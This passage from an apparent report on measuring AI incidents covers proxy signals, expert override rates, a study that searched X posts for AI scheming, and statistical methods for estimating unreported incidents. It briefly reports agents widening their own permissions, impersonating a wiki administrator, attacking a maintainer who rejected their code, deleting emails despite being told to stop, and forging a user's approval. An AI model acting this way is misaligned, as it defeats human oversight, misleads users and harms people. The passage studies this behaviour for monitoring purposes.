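The table lists possible AI counterparts to emergency-visit data. They are suggestions based on an analogy with public health and have no proven record as signals of AI incidents.

| Signal | Harm it could reveal | What else could make it rise |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets about an AI feature | Lost files, wrong answers, unauthorized charges | More users, or a new button for reporting problems |
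| Refunds and rollbacks to earlier software | Purchases or code changes that an agent got wrong | Seasonal sales or ordinary software bugs |
| Abuse complaints to hosting firms | Agents scanning or breaking into other people's systems, or sending scams | Conventional bots, or one person complaining repeatedly |
| Odd activity in code repositories | Agents deleting work, widening their own permissions or publishing malicious packages | More use of agents by developers |
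| Poison-center or crisis-line calls that mention chatbots | Dangerous medical advice or encouragement of self-harm | News stories, or staff starting to ask about chatbots |
| Staff overriding AI advice | Unsafe or mistaken recommendations | New staff, a policy change or a more visible warning |

Most of these organisations could send a daily count without revealing what anyone wrote, which should make them easier to recruit than sentinel sites. The team would also need a total from each one, such as all tickets or all calls, to adjust for volume.

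Staff would also need to collect the data consistently. For example, poison-center workers could ask every caller whether advice from a chatbot played a part. If only some workers asked, or if they started asking after a news story, the count could rise even if the harm had not.

Code repositories are a promising source because they record actions rather than complaints. In one case a user posted online, a Gemini agent edited a settings file to give itself write access to a repository it had only been allowed to read. A hosting service could measure what share of edits by known agent accounts expand the agent's own permissions.

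Public websites can also show odd behavior. Moody (2026) recounts in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that when OpenAI's agents took over the dormant German wiki, they made some edits from an account whose name differed from an administrator's by a single look-alike Cyrillic letter. Wiki hosts could track new accounts that imitate administrators' names this way, although human vandals use the same trick.

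### When staff override the advice

Kit Tempest-Walters proposes a more systematic signal in *Toward AI epidemiology*. In regulated work such as medicine or lending, software would condense each exchange between an expert and an AI system into eight fields. The first four would describe the task, the recommendation, the reasons for it and how serious a mistake would be. Another language model would fill the next two by scoring whether the recommendation follows the institution's policy and whether evidence supports its reasons. The last two would record whether the expert overrode the recommendation and what the expert chose instead.

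In his example, an AI system recommends rejecting a mortgage application because the applicant has a short employment history. The scoring model marks the reason as weakly supported. The expert overrides the recommendation and explains that the applicant has recovered from a past bankruptcy, and the system changes its answer to conditional approval. A single override is little evidence of a problem, but if experts keep overriding the same kind of recommendation, the institution has a reason to investigate. The replacement answers also show what the experts thought was wrong.

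Tempest-Walters acknowledges an important weakness in override rates. Experts see the scores before they decide, so a low score may prompt an override they wouldn't otherwise have made. They also scrutinize high-stakes cases more closely, which can raise the rate even when the advice is just as good.

The design also makes it easy to miss a dangerous recommendation that the scoring model wrongly approves, because when both scores are high, the output goes straight to the expert's sign-off and counts as not overridden. A site could reduce both problems by offering the override button on every output and hiding the scores for a random tenth of them. The override rate in that tenth would be a cleaner signal.

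Tempest-Walters has demonstrated the proposal on only 19 fictional rheumatology cases. The scoring model gave fairly consistent marks when it repeated the exercise, but he reconstructed the overrides from a published study rather than observing them. The model also gave a specialist board's treatment plans slightly lower marks for evidence than GPT-4's. He thinks this is partly because the board explained its plans briefly and used evidence from outside the guideline that the model had to work from. Low scores could therefore lead staff to question good advice.

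A falling override rate is ambiguous too. The advice may have improved, or busy staff may have stopped checking it.

### Searching X for signs of scheming

The most developed attempt to watch AI behavior through indirect signals is *Scheming in the wild*, a 2026 study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. It looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behavior such as ignoring instructions or lying to users. Its evidence came from conversations and agent runs that people shared on X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

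The search had four stages:

1. The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.
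4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The study calls the 183,420 posts transcripts, but they had only passed a generous screen, and the researchers don't treat them all as credible. The later scoring was much stricter. The researchers told the model to give zero to posts without a transcript, to penalize jokes, ordinary errors and behavior the user had provoked, and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

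| Score | Evidence | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear, and an innocent explanation is less likely, but partial, minor or not fully credible | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, but the behavior is limited | 152 |
| 7 | Strong and verifiable, with multi-step or noticeably covert behavior | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behavior | 0 |

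Almost three-quarters of the incidents barely qualified. The one that scored 8 involved an agent that proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

To check the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes larger differences more. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' combined scores, the best of nine models. That is encouraging, but the researchers used the same 52 posts to choose the model and to measure it, so its score is probably somewhat inflated.

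Removing duplicates had a large effect in a few cases. One story, about an agent that deleted hundreds of emails while its owner told it to stop, accounted for 112 posts. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, which reduced 895 posts to 809 groups. Matching by product and type of action then reduced the number of groups to 690.

A final review of every group with three or more posts corrected some mistakes. The software had merged six cases of Claude deleting data that were spread over more than two months, and the review separated them. It also split five posts about the coding platform Replit into five incidents, although two of them seem to be later reports of events already on the list. The study describes this review as manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it. Errors like these could shift the total slightly but not change the trend.

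### Does the rise mean that models behaved worse?

The study found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Incidents per post that passed the screen therefore nearly tripled.

This comparison shows that the rise is far too large to be chance, and that neither increased discussion of scheming nor a constant rate of false alarms can account for all of it. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were mistakes, the same error rate would produce only about 111 in the last month, when 319 were recorded. The researchers estimated that incidents grew by about 47 percent a month, or about 27 percent after allowing for the volume of discussion.

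But the comparison can't rule out changes in how people used AI. The amount of discussion is a poor measure of use, because a developer who starts running ten agents instead of one may not post more often. Several agent products appeared during the five months, including OpenClaw, the tool behind both the email deletion and the attack on the matplotlib maintainer. Agents also leave clearer evidence than chatbots. A screenshot of a deleted folder is more likely to score 5 than a screenshot of a strange answer, so a shift from chatbots to agents would raise the number of incidents per post even if neither became less reliable.

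A rise in posts may also reflect a change in posting habits. After a story spreads widely, people may start to photograph and share similar failures they would once have ignored. Merging duplicates removes repeated posts about the original event but not these new reports. The same problem undermined Google Flu Trends.

The table below uses invented numbers, apart from the 65 and 319 incidents, to show how different causes could produce the same rise.

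| Illustration | Agent runs | Incidents per million runs | Share that users post | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 13 million | 100 | 5% | 65 |
| Last month, if only behavior changed | 13 million | 491 | 5% | 319 |
| Last month, if only use changed | 64 million | 100 | 5% | about 319 |
| Last month, if use and posting both changed | 39 million | 100 | 8.2% | about 319 |

In the last row, agents are exactly as reliable as before, but use has tripled and users are somewhat more likely to post about a failure. Both changes are plausible for a new type of product. The researchers acknowledge that the rise could reflect wider use of agents or changes in reporting, and that their method can't determine the number of interactions in which scheming could have occurred.

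Later figures make the simple explanation that models are behaving worse less convincing. The team now runs a continuing Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) that the observatory recorded a peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March, then 158 incidents in June, or about 5.3 a day, and 306 in July. In the 30 days to August 7, the average was a record 11.3 a day. The actual rate of incidents could halve and then double within a few months, but so could the public's interest in posting about them.

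The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports that most of these events caused no significant harm, so many are not AI incidents in the sense used here. The researchers caution that posts on X give only a partial picture. News-based databases would miss most of these events. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers from May to July, and the OECD monitor covers all of July's events in a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

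Two additions would make the trend easier to interpret. Providers could publish the number of agent runs each month, which would give the observatory a better denominator. The researchers could also count posts with screenshots of ordinary agent failures, such as crashes. If those rose as fast as posts showing scheming, the likely cause would be more use or more posting.

Even without a reliable trend, the posts can reveal failures that a sentinel team hasn't thought to look for. In one post, Claude wrote a message approving its own plan to publish a website, carried out the plan, and then said that the user had sent the approval. A reviewer applying the earlier definition of a forbidden file deletion could easily mistake a message like that for the user's authorization. Sites should therefore record the sender of every message somewhere the agent can't edit, and reviewers should check that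 record before accepting an approval as genuine.

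## Estimating how many incidents go unreported

A count of complaints, posts or database entries leaves out every incident that nobody mentioned. To estimate the total, a team divides the count by the reporting completeness, which is the share of all incidents that the count includes. If a database holds 50 incidents and its completeness is 5 percent, about 1,000 took place.

Four methods can provide that percentage, or part of it. Most of the evidence on how well they work comes from drug safety, road safety and other fields with longer records than AI.

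| Method | What the team needs | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A fuller record of the same kind of incident | The fuller record misses few incidents, or a known share |
| Chain of multipliers | The share of incidents that get past each step between harm and report | All the shares describe the same group of incidents |
| Capture-recapture | At least two lists with some incidents in common | An incident on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other |
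| Nowcasting | The date of each incident and the date of its report | Reports arrive as quickly as they used to |

### Checking a list against a fuller record

In an audit, the team takes a record that should be nearly complete and checks how much of it appears on the list. Such records are rare for AI, but one example is California's mandatory collision reports, which Abraham and colleagues compared with the AI Incident Database.

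Drug safety researchers have done many audits, because most countries rely on doctors and patients to report side effects voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported to the voluntary system. In the median study, 94 percent had gone unreported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

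That range matters more than the median. If 94 percent of cases are missing, the team has to multiply its count by about 17 to estimate the total. The multiplier is about 6 at 82 percent and 50 at 98 percent, so someone who applied this review's figures to AI incidents could justify totals that differ ninefold.

Serious harm isn't reliably reported either. In general practice, a median of 95 percent of all drug side effects went unreported, compared with 80 percent of the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious side effects was still 95 percent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes two studies of severe skin reactions. Canada's national program received reports of 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away, while staff at one Australian center had reported 71.6 percent of severe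 skin reactions to drugs. The review also cites a study of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, in which fewer than half the cases were reported. A team should therefore measure the reporting rate separately for each type of AI incident and each reporting system.

An audit can sometimes compare rates instead of matching individual cases. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for two eye medicines. For each, it compared the number of voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in a study that actively looked for them.

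A sentinel system could do the same for AI. In the first year of the earlier invented example, a database received 2 reports per million conversations while reviewers at the sentinel sites found 50 cases per million, so the reporting rate was 4 percent of the rate the reviewers found. Because the reviewers caught only half of the cases, the database's true completeness was 2 percent. This calculation needs no names or transcripts from the database, but it fails if the sites are safer or riskier than the rest of the population.

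The fuller record used to audit a database can also be incomplete. Studies cited in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) linked police files to hospital records and found that the police files were missing injured people who should have been in them. If an AI team audits a database against an incomplete record, it will probably overestimate the share of incidents the database captures, because incidents missing from the official record are also less likely to be in the database.

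### When two records define an incident differently

Before estimating how many incidents are missing, the team has to make sure that both records use the same criteria for including events. US rules require driverless-car operators to report crashes far too minor for most drivers to report to the police. In 41 percent of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour.

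Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had to deal with this when comparing the types of crash in the operators' reports with those in a national sample of police reports. The operators' file held 828 relevant crashes from 2021 to 2024. How many of them would have reached the police if a person had been driving depends on the test:

| Test for a crash that people would report | Crashes that pass |
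|---|---|
| An injury above the most minor level, or an airbag deployment | 103 |
| The same, or a tow truck for the other vehicle | 119 |
| The same, or a tow truck for any vehicle | 243 |
| A language model judges that a reasonable person would report it | 230 |
| The same, including doubtful cases | 295 |

Counting tows makes a large difference because operators tow any car that can't resume driving by itself, however light the damage. In the full file of 2,450 crashes, the driverless car alone needed a tow in 791, and the other vehicle needed one in 159. Jang ran the comparison under every definition and claimed a difference only if it held under all of them. An AI team could do the same with a strict and a loose case definition.

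Written accounts can also make a case look less serious than it was. In at least 237 of the 512 crashes where the operator's form named a police agency, the operator's description didn't mention the police. The description also omitted the airbag in at least 20 of 112 crashes where the form recorded one. A reviewer who classified AI incidents from news summaries alone would probably underestimate the severity of some incidents too.

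### What crash studies do with a borrowed multiplier

Studies that compare driverless cars with human drivers often correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's safety page uses a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Police data therefore contain the other 68 percent, and dividing by 0.68 raises the human injury crash rate by 47 percent.

After correcting for unreported crashes, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars have 0.67, which is 82 percent lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would be about 74 percent lower. Waymo's rate is lower either way because the gap between the two rates is much larger than the correction.

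Waymo doesn't correct for underreporting in its other two main comparisons, which cover airbag deployments and serious injuries. It says there is no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. If the police miss some of these crashes, the uncorrected figures make human drivers look safer than they are, which makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

Minor crashes are much harder to correct for. Drivers often repair a dented bumper privately or ignore it. The page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60 percent in one passage and 69.7 percent in another, which may be a typing error. These shares give multipliers of 2.5 and 3.3. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) estimates 77 percent for passenger vehicles in rear-end collisions, which gives a multiplier of 4.3.

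The share of crashes that go unreported also varies by place. In release notes from September 2025, Waymo (2025) said it had stopped showing results for police-reported crashes, partly because California police data systematically leave out crashes that only damage property. A national multiplier would undercorrect the California counts. Waymo also acknowledges it can't easily put a margin of error on the injury figure, since the estimate combines police data, insurance data and a telephone survey.

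Reports may capture only a few percent of AI incidents, so an underreporting multiplier borrowed from elsewhere would affect the estimate far more than it would where reporting is more complete. A team that uses one should publish the uncorrected count next to the corrected one.

### How few incidents appear in company filings

An audit can also use an incident database as the fuller record. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) checked whether companies listed on US stock exchanges had told investors about incidents in the AI Incident Database.

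Researchers began with 1,389 AI incidents from 2019 to 2026. For 307 of them, they could identify a listed US company that had developed or used the system, or had a looser connection to it. For each of these, they searched 12 months of the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
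| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

In 194 of the 278 cases, the general language matched either the technology or the type of harm, but not both.

The search seems to have missed little. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found nothing they had overlooked. The count of three legal consequences is less certain because a second reader put all three in other categories, so seven disclosures is an upper limit.

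Companies may have had good reasons for leaving the other 300 out. Securities law requires companies to disclose information that matters to investors, and most of these incidents probably had little effect on a large company's finances. The incidents they did disclose mostly involved large losses or legal action. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise.

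British companies also rarely disclose harm from AI. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to search 9,821 annual reports and found seven that disclosed any. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025.

These figures measure the completeness of company filings, not of the AI Incident Database. The US study left out incidents that never reached the database, as well as 243 that involved private companies. Filings also can't serve as a second list for capture-recapture here, because the researchers searched them only for incidents they already knew about.

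### Following an incident from harm to report

When there is no fuller record, a team can divide the route from harm to report into steps and estimate how many incidents get past each one:

reports = incidents × share noticed × share linked to AI × share reported × share accepted

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people notice half of all incidents and realise that AI played a part in 40 percent of those. They report a tenth of the incidents they link to AI, and half of those reports are accepted into the database. Multiplying the four shares gives 0.01, so 30 database entries would represent 3,000 incidents.

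Errors in the shares also multiply. If all four shares were off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the total could be as low as about 600 or as high as about 15,000. If the errors were unrelated, a reasonable range would be about 1,300 to 6,800.

Surveys are the obvious way to estimate the steps, and the telephone survey behind the US crash figures is a precedent. Respondents to a survey on AI incidents would say whether they had experienced a specific kind of harm in the past three months, how they knew AI was involved, and whom they told.

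*75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) reports similar data for firms. In a survey by the standards organisation BSI, three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. This suggests that many failures never enter any system that could produce a report. But neither percentage can be used directly in the chain, because a failure need not cause harm and a firm with one failure counts the same as a firm with a hundred.

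Each share also needs the right denominator. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of health workers and found that, on average, 46.9 percent had encountered a side effect and 41.8 percent had reported one in the past 12 months. If the 41.8 percent is a share of the workers who had encountered a side effect, fewer than half of them reported one. If it is a share of all workers, nearly 90 percent of those who had encountered one reported it. Either way, a worker who saw ten reactions and reported one counts as having reported, so the share of reactions reported could be much lower.

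The review also found that about a third of the health workers didn't know how to report. An AI survey should ask whether respondents know how to report incidents, because a reporting button could be an easy fix.

Surveys can greatly overestimate rare harms when even a few respondents misunderstand the question. Suppose 10 of 10,000 respondents have suffered a serious AI incident, and 1 percent of the others misunderstand the question and say yes. About 110 people would report an incident, and about 100 of them would be mistaken. To exclude the mistaken reports, interviewers would have to ask follow-up questions and check each answer against the case definition.

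A team with good logs could start the chain earlier, with failures instead of incidents. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) express the expected loss from one automated decision as the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure leads to harm, times the average size of the loss. The chance that a failure leads to harm depends on how much the system can do before a person intervenes, so two sites with the same failure rate may have very different incident rates.

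Srivastava and Sah's main example also shows how a chain can go wrong. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. They divide that loss by an assumed maximum of $500 million and an assumed 0.9 chance of harm, and get a 98 percent chance of failure per deployment. But nobody can tell from a single loss how likely it was beforehand, so an AI team shouldn't estimate a missing share from one dramatic incident.

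### Estimating a total from two overlapping lists

Ecologists developed capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 30 percent of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about 30 percent of the population.

With incidents, two lists take the place of the two batches. Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 24 are on both. The first list contains 30 percent of the incidents on the second, so it probably contains about 30 percent of all incidents, which gives a total of 400. Chapman's formula adjusts this slightly, because the simple version tends to be too high when the overlap is small:

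total = (120 + 1)(80 + 1) / (24 + 1) − 1 = 391

The two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 24, or 176 different incidents. That is 45 percent of the estimated total.

With list sizes a and b and an overlap of m, the usual formula for the variance is:

variance = (a + 1)(b + 1)(a − m)(b − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

The estimated variance is 3,242, so the standard error is 57. The 95 percent confidence interval for the total number of incidents runs from about 279 to 503, so the two lists together could contain from 35 to 63 percent of all incidents.

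Now suppose the editors of both lists find incidents by reading the same news. An incident that makes headlines tends to end up on both lists, and one that doesn't ends up on neither. The lists still have 120 and 80 incidents, but they share 60:

total = (121 × 81) / 61 − 1 = 160

The lists now contain 140 different incidents, and completeness appears to be 88 percent. If the true total is still 391, completeness is actually 36 percent. The confidence interval for the total runs from 146 to 174, much narrower than before, so the estimate looks more precise even though it is worse.

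Other problems can push the estimate in either direction:

| Problem | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists draw on the same news | Too large | Too low |
| Severe incidents are easier to find for both lists | Too large | Too low |
| Reviewers treat two separate incidents as one | Too large | Too low |
| The lists cover different countries or languages | Too small | Too high |
| One list accepts near misses and the other doesn't | Too small | Too high |
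| Reviewers fail to recognise the same incident on both lists | Too small | Too high |

Matching errors can greatly change the estimate. If reviewers recognised only 16 of the 24 shared incidents, it would rise from 391 to about 576. Aviation researchers can often match records by an aircraft's registration and the date, and they still make mistakes. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) describes a scoring program that matched a crash in Indiana with one in Burma. Both aircraft were transport planes of the same type, from the same air force, and they crashed on the same day with the same number of deaths. AI incidents seldom have an identifier as useful as a registration number, and two users of the same coding agent could easily lose a database in the same week.

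### Why the two main AI databases are a poor pair

Using the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor for this method would run into the problem in the 88 percent example, even though different organisations run them and both cover the whole world. The OECD monitor uses only news articles, and Chincholikar and Chawla describe the AI Incident Database as "media-derived", so an incident without press coverage has almost no chance of appearing in either.

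A large overlap would show that both databases are good at collecting widely reported incidents. At best, the formula would estimate how many incidents appeared in the news, not how many happened. The OECD presents its monitor as an evidence base for policymakers, so officials who see an inflated estimate of its completeness could conclude that few incidents are missed.

Differences in definition could partly hide an underestimate of unreported incidents. The OECD monitor includes hazards, and it may split one event into several if coverage lasts more than four days. Both would reduce the measured overlap and raise the estimate. The increase might cancel out the underestimate, but nobody could tell from the result.

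An estimate based on comparing lists can also fail because one list contains the other. Kolomiiets combined aviation records from 128 sources into a collection of 279,485 occurrences, each representing one aircraft's involvement in an event. Kolomiiets originally planned to compare the collection with two worldwide accident compilations and estimate how many events all three had missed, but dropped the estimate because both compilations were by then among the 128 sources.

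In the earlier example, if the team had copied the second list into the first, the first would have grown from 120 incidents to 176, and all 80 incidents on the second would be on both. The formula would then give a total of 176, the same as the length of the first list. Copying one list into the other would always make the larger list appear complete in this way. Kolomiiets points out that a statistical model of dependence can't correct this error, because such models apply to lists compiled separately. A simple coverage percentage would fail for the same reason.

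The Agent Incident Registry has a similar limitation because Kumar and colleagues drew some of its records from existing incident databases. Before comparing two lists of AI incidents, a team should trace where each entry came from and remove any that were copied from one list to the other. It should also be wary of treating two searches of the same records as independent. Anthropic, for example, designed its largest search after studying the incidents its earlier scans had found.

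### Modeling the dependence between lists

Two lists can overlap too much even if their editors never see the same article. In an invented example, each list contains 80 percent of prominent incidents and 5 percent of obscure ones, and the lists are independent within each group.

| Illustration | Prominent | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| On list A | 80 | 45 | 125 |
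| On list B | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| On both | 64 | about 2 | about 66 |
| Estimate (A × B ÷ both) | 100 | 900 | about 236 |

Analyzing the groups separately gives the correct total of 1,000, while combining them gives 236. A team should therefore split its incidents by severity, country or type of harm before applying the formula, but a group with two shared incidents is too small for a reliable estimate.

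The team can't tell from two lists whether they are independent, as the basic method assumes. Two lists provide three counts: the incidents on the first list alone, on the second alone, and on both. The method uses all three to estimate the total number of incidents and the share that each list contains, so no count is left to test the assumption. Three lists provide seven counts, enough to estimate how strongly each pair of lists is related, but the team still has to assume that there is no additional relationship among all three.

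*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) uses four lists to estimate how many migrants died at sea from 2014 to 2025. The data come from the International Organization for Migration's Missing Migrants Project, a database that records the sources for each incident. Zens and Sigman sorted these sources into four types. UN and other intergovernmental bodies had reported 72 percent of the recorded incidents, the media 30 percent, charities and other civil society groups 17 percent, and governments 11 percent.

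Their model sorts incidents into hidden groups, much like the prominent and obscure incidents above, but infers the groups from the patterns of reporting. It also allows the chance that an incident is reported to vary with the number of deaths and over time. The media were the strongest source in 2014 and 2015, but UN bodies later overtook them.

| | Recorded | Estimated total (95% interval) | Share recorded |
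|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,562 | 2,170 to 2,952 | 53% to 72% |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 31,922 to 41,413 | 62% to 81% |

The records include a larger share of all deaths than of all incidents because small incidents are the most likely to go unrecorded. AI incident databases may have the same pattern, which would make the typical recorded incident more severe than the typical incident overall.

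The model can't correct for the fact that all four lists passed through the same team at the Missing Migrants Project, which Zens and Sigman call a "meta-observer". If staff learned of a shipwreck from a UN office, they might not have recorded that a newspaper covered it too. The overlap would then look too small, and the estimated total would be too high. Zens and Sigman therefore describe their result as the number of deaths missing from the project's records. They also repeated the analysis with three and with five types of source to check how much the grouping affected the estimate.

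Someone could sort the reports in the AI Incident Database the same way, into news stories, court records, company statements and research papers. The database's editors would be the meta-observer, and the estimate would have the same limitation.

A better approach is to use lists that depend on different people noticing different things. At one sentinel site, the transcript screen and users' complaints are a reasonable pair, because neither list is built from the other and transcript identifiers make matching easy. If the screen leads to 90 confirmed cases, complaints lead to 20, and 12 are on both lists, Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 146. The site has found 98 of these, or 67 percent. The estimated total is probably still somewhat low, since obvious failures are more likely to appear on both lists.

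### Correcting for reports that haven't arrived yet

The most recent months in a database nearly always show too few incidents because many reports have not yet arrived. Driverless-car incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database. Nowcasting estimates how many incidents from a recent period will eventually appear, based on how quickly earlier reports arrived.

The invented table below groups incidents by when they happened and shows how many the database contained after each further quarter.

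| Incidents from | After 1 quarter | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 40 | 60 | 72 | 80 |
| April to June | 50 | 75 | 90 | |
| July to September | 44 | 66 | | |
| October to December | 60 | | | |

Reading the latest figure in each row gives 80, 90, 66 and 60, which looks like an improvement in the second half of the year. The correction takes three steps:

1. Find how much the counts grow from the first quarter to the second. For the three rows with both figures, the total rises from 134 to 201, or by a factor of 1.5.
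2. Do the same for the later columns. The factors are 1.2 and 1.11.
3. Multiply each row's latest count by the factors it still has to go through. The last row becomes 60 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.11, or about 120.

The corrected counts are 80, 100, 88 and 120, so incidents were rising overall. Insurers use the same calculation, called the chain-ladder method, to decide how much money to set aside for claims that customers haven't filed yet.

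The method assumes that the reporting delay stays the same. In the example, half of the reports arrive within one quarter. If the database hired more editors in October and 75 percent now arrived that quickly, the last row should be corrected to 80 instead of 120. A team can check whether the delay has changed by looking at the publication dates of the underlying articles. If the editors are adding newer articles than they used to, the old correction factors no longer apply.

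The table also needs to cover the longest delays. The factors above assume that no reports arrive after a year, but the AI Incident Database has added an arrest almost four years after a television station reported it. In the study of company filings, about three of the seven disclosures appeared within six months and the rest within the next six. Extending the search to 24 months added none, but seven cases are too few to establish a pattern.

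Recent incidents can also distort a completeness figure. Of the 307 incidents in that study, 55 were too recent to have a full year of filings. Excluding them raises the share with any specific disclosure from 2.3 to 2.8 percent.

Nowcasting adds only the incidents that somebody will eventually report, so a team has to apply it before correcting for completeness. Suppose a database has 60 incidents from the last quarter so far, and nowcasting estimates that it will eventually have 120. If the database's completeness is 45 percent, the estimated total is 120 divided by 0.45, or about 267. Dividing the unadjusted 60 by 0.45 would give only half that total.

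A completeness estimate can also go out of date. Kolomiiets cites research showing that voluntary reports in US commercial aviation tend to rise after accidents, and that news coverage per fatal accident grew between 1996 and 2017 even as accidents became rarer. A team that measured completeness before a famous AI incident should measure it again afterwards.

### Incidents that no list can contain

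Capture-recapture uses the incidents that reached at least one list to estimate how many reached none. It misses any type of incident that has no chance of reaching a list, because those incidents don't affect the overlap between lists. If 1,000 such incidents happened alongside the 391 in the earlier example, the lists would still have 120 and 80 entries, with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 391.

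Several kinds of AI incident probably belong in this group:

- Nobody notices the harm, as when an assistant leaves a warning sign out of a patient's notes and the patient's later decline seems natural.
- The victim never learns that AI was involved, as when software rejects a job application without explanation.
- Each loss is too small to report, as when a pricing agent overcharges a million people by a few cents.
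- An offender uses an open-weight model on a private computer, and the victim sees an ordinary scam.
- An agent causes the damage in a system that keeps no logs, and the owner blames a hardware fault.

Near misses inside AI companies can also go unreported. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, report that US law does not broadly require developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behavior that hasn't caused concrete harm. If the company doesn't disclose the event and no outsider is affected, it won't appear on any public list.

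More incident lists, or a better model of how the lists depend on one another, won't help count incidents that nobody suspected. To find those, the team has to look for harm without waiting for someone to suspect it. It could ask experts to repeat a random sample of AI-assisted decisions without seeing the AI's answer, or contact a random sample of users a month after an AI gave them medical advice.

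Even a small search of this kind can set an upper limit on the share of incidents that the lists contain. If a random check of hiring decisions found 20 wrongful rejections and none appeared on any list, the team could be 95 percent confident that the lists contain less than 14 percent of such cases.

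## Weighing coverage, bias and cost

Methods that find unnoticed harm, such as contacting users a month after an AI system gave them medical advice, cost far more than collecting news stories. A team with a fixed budget has to decide what it most needs to learn. The CDC's guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems can help because they list nine attributes to assess, along with the direct cost of running the system.

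The table assesses six options on the nine attributes. Public-post monitoring means searching social media, as researchers did with posts on X. The mixed system combines compulsory reporting of severe events, open reporting of everything else and a sentinel network. Judgments marked (AI) rest at least partly on data about AI systems. The others carry over from public health and similar fields, or follow from how such a system would work.

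| Attribute | News-based databases | Mandatory reporting | Public-post monitoring | Provider self-monitoring | Sentinel network | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of cases caught | Low (AI) | Higher for covered events, none for others (AI) | Unknown, probably low | Medium on its own service (AI) | High at the sites, low overall | Highest |
| Positive predictive value: share of reports that are cases | Medium (AI) | High if the rules are narrow | Medium (AI) | High after human review | High after human review | Varies by source |
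| Representativeness: how well the cases reflect all cases | Low (AI) | Good within the law's scope (AI) | Low | Low across the market (AI) | Good if sites are random | Good if it includes random sites |
| Timeliness: speed from event to report | A day to many months (AI) | Days, if companies meet deadlines | Days | Immediate to months (AI) | Days to weeks | Fast for severe events |
| Acceptability: willingness to take part | High, since nobody has to agree | Low | High, if the platform allows it | High for the provider | Uncertain | Medium |
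| Simplicity: ease of operation | High | Low (AI) | Medium (AI) | Medium | Low | Lowest |
| Flexibility: ease of adapting to new harms | High | Low | High | High | Medium | High |
| Data quality: complete and accurate records | Low (AI) | Medium (AI) | Low (AI) | High (AI) | High | Uneven |
| Stability: reliable operation over the years | Medium (AI) | High while the law stands | Low | Medium (AI) | Medium | High, since one source can outlast another |

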